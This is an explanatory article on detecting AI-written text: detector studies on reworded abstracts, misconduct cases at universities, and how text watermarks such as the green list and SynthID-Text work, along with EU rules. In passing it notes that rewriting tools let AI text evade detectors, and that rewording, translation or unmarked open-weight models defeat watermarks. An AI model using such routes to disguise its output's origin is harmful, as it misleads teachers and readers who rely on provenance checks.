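Even when a detector correctly flags a text as worded by a model, the student may have done the research, made the argument and written a full draft. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a study from the University of Notre Dame, tests detectors on such work. The researchers collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to improve its prose and write a new one from the body of the article.

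Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–15. After Gemini reworded them, Pangram flagged 64.4% and GPTZero 37.6%. For reworded abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 80.1% and GPTZero 48.5%. When Gemini instead wrote the abstracts from the articles, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%.

Whether a flag on a reworded abstract counts as an error depends on how one labels the text. The researchers had no record of how the authors wrote, so they used proxy labels, counting the originals as human and Gemini's output as AI. The human label is safe for 2013–15, but authors in 2023–25 may already have used AI. So although Pangram flagged 14.9% of the recent originals and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, the researchers do not call these flags false positives.

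A reworded abstract can reasonably be classed as AI text or as a person's work with help on the language. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the older reworded abstracts. Under the first classification, those flags were correct and the detector missed the other 35.6%, but under the second, every flag was a false positive. Only the university's rules can determine which classification applies, because the detector's output is the same either way.

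The researchers call these edits light and present the flags as a penalty for honest students, which goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. Their prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, without limiting it to grammar, and many universities would prohibit that much rewriting. The experiment also used published abstracts rather than student essays. The basic result has some support elsewhere. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a study of letters in which detectors classified 97% to 100% of the originals as human but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them.

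Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) explain in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* why better detectors would not remove the ambiguity about what counts as AI-generated text. Researchers use several definitions, and an essay can meet some but not others. If a model supplied 40% of an essay's tokens, the essay would count as AI-generated under a 30% threshold but not under a 50% threshold. Under a definition based on purpose, the answer depends on what the student asked the model to do, which a detector cannot determine from the finished essay alone.

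Students who hide their use of AI may also be flagged less often than those who only use it to polish their work. The Notre Dame researchers ran the AI texts through Undetectable AI, a program that rewrites text to evade detection, and both detectors then missed at least 96% of them. But in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 tests, Pangram caught nearly all the longer passages rewritten by a similar program, so the result varies with the software and its version. The Notre Dame researchers did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made sense.

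### Should teachers use the score at all?

One answer is to treat a flag as a reason to ask questions. In Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025), the director of innovative learning for Florida's Broward school district, which has more than 230,000 students, says the district uses Turnitin for "conversation and feedback, not grading". The Notre Dame researchers would also allow a score as one part of a wider review. If a detector is good enough that its flags are right 98% of the time, a flag is a sensible reason to look at an essay again.

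The University of Minnesota recommends against using detectors at all. Its *What Faculty Should Know About GenAI Detectors* cites false positives, bias and the ease of evasion. The university also has no licence for a detector, so teachers who use one hand students' work to an outside company without the students' consent, a problem that better accuracy would not fix. The university advises teachers to talk to students about how they did the work, and to build drafts and outlines into assignments.

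An inquiry can harm a student. Australian Catholic University, which relied on Turnitin's detector, registered nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). A deputy vice-chancellor called those figures substantially overstated and said that the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. That share is not a false positive rate, because investigators can dismiss a true allegation for lack of proof or uphold a false one. One nursing student waited six months with "results withheld" on her transcript. The university has since dropped the tool.

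Without a detector, though, teachers fall back on their own sense of what AI writing looks like. At the University of Minnesota, four graders suspected that a doctoral student had used AI in a 2024 exam, and the university expelled him. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the hearing panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and also pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony. The panel did not rely on detector evidence. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026, finding that substantial evidence supported it.

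The graders' intuition is probably the weakest item on that list. In the admissions study, five admissions officers judged up to 100 essays each, and their ratings had an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. The study treated GPTZero's verdicts as correct, but the officers were much less accurate than good detectors are on texts of known origin. Banning detectors while trusting experienced readers to spot AI could therefore produce more false accusations.

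On this evidence, the better policy is to allow a detector with a very low false positive rate on similar writing, and to use it only to decide whom to talk to. That conversation should come before any penalty. Neither Hahn nor the Davis professor could check the detector's flag from the text alone. Hahn asked for notes and resolved it in a call, while the Davis student learned of the accusation from the web page that showed his zero.

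### What drafts and oral questioning add

Unlike a finished essay, drafts, notes and edit histories record how the text was written. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, recommends asking for them. In its *Casework note*, the OIA places the burden of proof on the university and tells panels to share any detector report with the student. If a panel compares the essay with the student's earlier work, it should say which pieces it is using.

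The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a complaint from an autistic student whose university had given their essay a mark of zero. The student had described their planning and notes, and said that the software had also flagged an earlier essay that the university accepted as the student's own work. The university's panel had read the essay and had not relied on the detector alone, but it had not properly considered this evidence. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university found no misconduct when it reconsidered the case.

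A university can check references without judging style. In another case, Turnitin flagged a postgraduate essay that also cited works that did not exist. The student blamed poor record-keeping and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university failed the student without explaining why it found this unconvincing, and offered to reconsider after the OIA questioned its reasoning. Invented references are a fault in an essay whoever wrote it. They are also much better evidence of chatbot use than an even style, because a chatbot readily produces them and a student who has read the sources has little reason to.

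An oral examination, or viva, tests whether students understand what they submitted. It sometimes settles the case, as when a student told examiners that AI had helped write a dissertation, and the OIA rejected the student's later complaint. But a student can study an AI-written essay before the viva, or forget the details of an essay they wrote themselves. The OIA upheld a complaint from another student who said a long delay before the viva had affected their recall, and it advises taking such delays into account.

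A panel that already believes the detector may also misinterpret the student's answers. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a non-native English speaker who mentioned in a viva that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

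Professional writers now face similar accusations, often without a formal procedure for answering them. Johnston's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports on editors who screen submissions with detectors and on writers who say detectors wrongly flagged their work. In 2026 the newsletter platform Substack announced a partnership with Pangram that lets readers scan posts for AI writing. One critic, quoted in CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), called the arrangement "guilty until proven human". A reader can scan a post and publish the result without asking to see a draft.

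## Would watermarking AI text work better?

All the detectors described so far infer a text's origin from how it reads. A watermark is a signal that the model's developer adds to the text for a detector to find. As the model writes, a secret key influences which token it picks when several would do, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers cannot see. Anyone with the key can test a text for that pattern.

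A person writing without the model should match the pattern only by chance, whether the prose is conventional or strange, so the US Constitution, a TOEFL essay and an office memo would all be about equally unlikely to set off the detector. In theory, how well a detector can work is limited by how much human and machine writing differ, and a watermark deliberately adds a difference that anyone with the key can detect.

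Ars Technica covered watermarking in October 2024, when Google released its text watermark, SynthID-Text, as open-source software. The report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Offers Its AI Watermarking Tech As Free Open Source Toolkit*, called the release "an easy, seemingly robust way" for the industry to mark AI output but warned of important limitations.

### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed one of the first watermarks for chatbots. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the preceding token and a secret key to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, which are the same size in the simplest version. The same key and preceding token always give the same split, so a detector with the key can reconstruct every split and count how many tokens in a text were green.

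In the strict version, the model may use only green tokens. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains that the chance of an unmarked text of T tokens containing no red ones is 1/2ᵀ. For 20 tokens, that is about one in a million. However, the restriction can cause errors when only one word will do. If "Paris" is on the red list after "the capital of France is", the model has to write something false.

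The "soft" version avoids most of this damage. A model first gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(lₖ) / [exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + … + exp(l_N)]

where lₖ is the score of token k and N is the size of the vocabulary. The soft version adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token. If δ is 2, each green token's weight grows about 7.4 times before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. When two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if "Paris" is red and starts at 99.9%, it falls only to 99.3%, even if every alternative is green. The watermark therefore acts mainly where the model has a real choice.

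To test a text, the detector compares the number of green tokens, G, with the number expected by chance:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

In an unmarked text of 200 tokens, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. A count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations above the expected number. Chance would produce a count that high less than once in 100 million texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when its count is more than 4 standard deviations above the expected number, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

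That rate is calculated from the scheme itself, so it doesn't depend on a sample of essays that may not resemble a particular student's. The calculation assumes that the detector counts a repeated phrase only once, because every copy gives the same result. A university checking 100,000 human-written essays would expect about 3 false flags, compared with 500 at the 0.5% rate assumed earlier for a good commercial detector.

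### How SynthID-Text chooses tokens

A green list changes the model's probabilities, so it can affect the writing. SynthID-Text can leave those probabilities unchanged on average. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which picks each token by a knockout tournament. Google added SynthID-Text to the Gemini chatbot in May 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024).

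For a tournament of m rounds, the program draws 2ᵐ candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear many times. The key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking value, such as 0 or 1, for every token in each round. The program compares candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher value, breaking ties at random. The winner of the final round becomes the next token.

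Suppose a model is equally likely to continue "The weather today was cold and" with "grey" or "overcast", and a one-round tournament chooses between two candidates drawn from it. Half the time both candidates are the same word, so the values assigned by the key make no difference. If the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" wins whenever the candidates differ, which raises its overall probability to 75%. With the values reversed its probability is 25%, and with equal values it stays at 50%. These cases balance out over many contexts, so "grey" still appears half the time.

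However, the chosen word now has the value 1 in 62.5% of cases, instead of 50%. The detector checks for this excess across the whole text, without needing to run the language model. Further rounds add more evidence. If the model had given "grey" a probability of 99%, the chosen word would have the value 1 in only 50.5% of cases and would provide almost no evidence.

Google tested how watermarking affects the quality of Gemini's responses by marking some and leaving others unmarked. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the researchers analysed about 20 million responses and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is good evidence that users did not notice a loss of quality, although such ratings are crude and could miss small changes. The trial did not measure how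 often the detector found the watermark or how often it flagged human writing.

### Weak and missing marks

Each choice of token adds only a little evidence, so a watermark is easier to detect in longer passages. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector found the company's current watermark, textGrain, in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). These were psychology texts, tested with a target false positive rate of 1%. Detection was "substantially lower" on subjects such as mathematics, where the wording is less flexible.

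*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% on 256-token outputs at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. In Mistral's own comparison, these rates were higher than those of comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain.

These results are no better than Pangram's on text generated from plain prompts in Epoch AI's test, though that test used longer passages. Watermarking's predictable false positive rate is a stronger argument for it than any increase in the amount of AI text caught.

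Predictable text is a problem for watermarks too, but it leads to missed AI text instead of false accusations. A model leaves little or no mark when it has almost no freedom in choosing the words. Google DeepMind gives the examples of a question about the capital of France and a request to recite a Wordsworth poem. The same would be true of a chatbot reciting the Constitution from memory. Rewording or translating a marked text also weakens the signal.

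A detector can find only watermarks it has the key for. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models, but *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's key cannot identify text from another company's model, even if that text is watermarked. A teacher who wanted to check an essay against all the main chatbots would need access to each company's detector.

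Models with downloadable weights are a bigger problem for watermarking. SynthID-Text and the green list are applied by the program that picks each token, and neither is part of the model's weights. Anyone who runs a downloaded model controls that program and can run it without a watermark.

### Why OpenAI held back its first watermark

OpenAI had a working text watermark by 2024 but did not release it. The company confirmed that the watermark existed after The Wall Street Journal reported on it that August. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024), OpenAI said that the detector worked well despite small changes to the text but that people could easily evade it. Its false positive rate on individual texts was low, but even a low rate produces many errors across a large volume of writing.

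OpenAI also worried about non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. This concern differs from the bias that Liang and colleagues found, in which detectors flagged essays that people had written themselves. A watermark detector would correctly identify that ChatGPT had chosen some of the words, but many of the people it flagged might have used ChatGPT only for help with the language.

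OpenAI's position changed with European law. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, presents the textGrain watermark as a response to the EU's AI Act, but still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo reports that OpenAI planned to start marking eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks, but would not mark their text by default elsewhere. Businesses that use selected OpenAI models through its programming interface can turn on the watermark in any country.

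### Legal duties in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty took effect for new systems on 2 August 2026. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that a later regulation gave providers of systems already on the EU market until 2 December. The duty now covers both groups, but Article 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied.

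The Act does not prescribe a particular watermark. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have accepted, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. The rules exempt very short text. A co-chair of the group that drafted the code put the threshold at 200 tokens, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). She told critics who feared that watermarks would make AI writing worse that quality suffers only in very short texts.

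Article 50(4) sets a separate duty for organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that AI generated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Neither duty requires a student to tell a teacher about using a chatbot.

US federal law does not require watermarks on AI output. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, points out that California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. China requires both visible and hidden labels.

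For now, the European rule does little to help a teacher who suspects that AI wrote an essay. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, and in August Anthropic said only that it would soon offer one. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, proposed an early text watermark in 2022. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

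### What a result would prove

Finding Claude's watermark would show that Claude had probably chosen some of the words, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. If a student writes an essay in Kazakh and has Claude translate it, Anthropic says the English version will carry the watermark, because Claude chose every word. If Claude corrects the grammar of an English draft, it may leave too little of the watermark to detect.

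A missing watermark proves even less about whether AI wrote a text. The text may be too short or too predictable to carry a detectable watermark, or someone may have reworded it. It may have come from a model released before its developer began marking text, from ChatGPT in a country where OpenAI does not mark by default, or from a downloaded model. The detector may also have the wrong key.

Suppose that AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, and that half of those 200 contain a watermark the university has the key to detect. If the detector finds 95% of the watermarked essays and wrongly flags 1% of all the others, it would leave 896 essays unflagged, including 104 written by AI. An unflagged essay would therefore still have about a 12% chance of being written by AI, down from 20% before the test.
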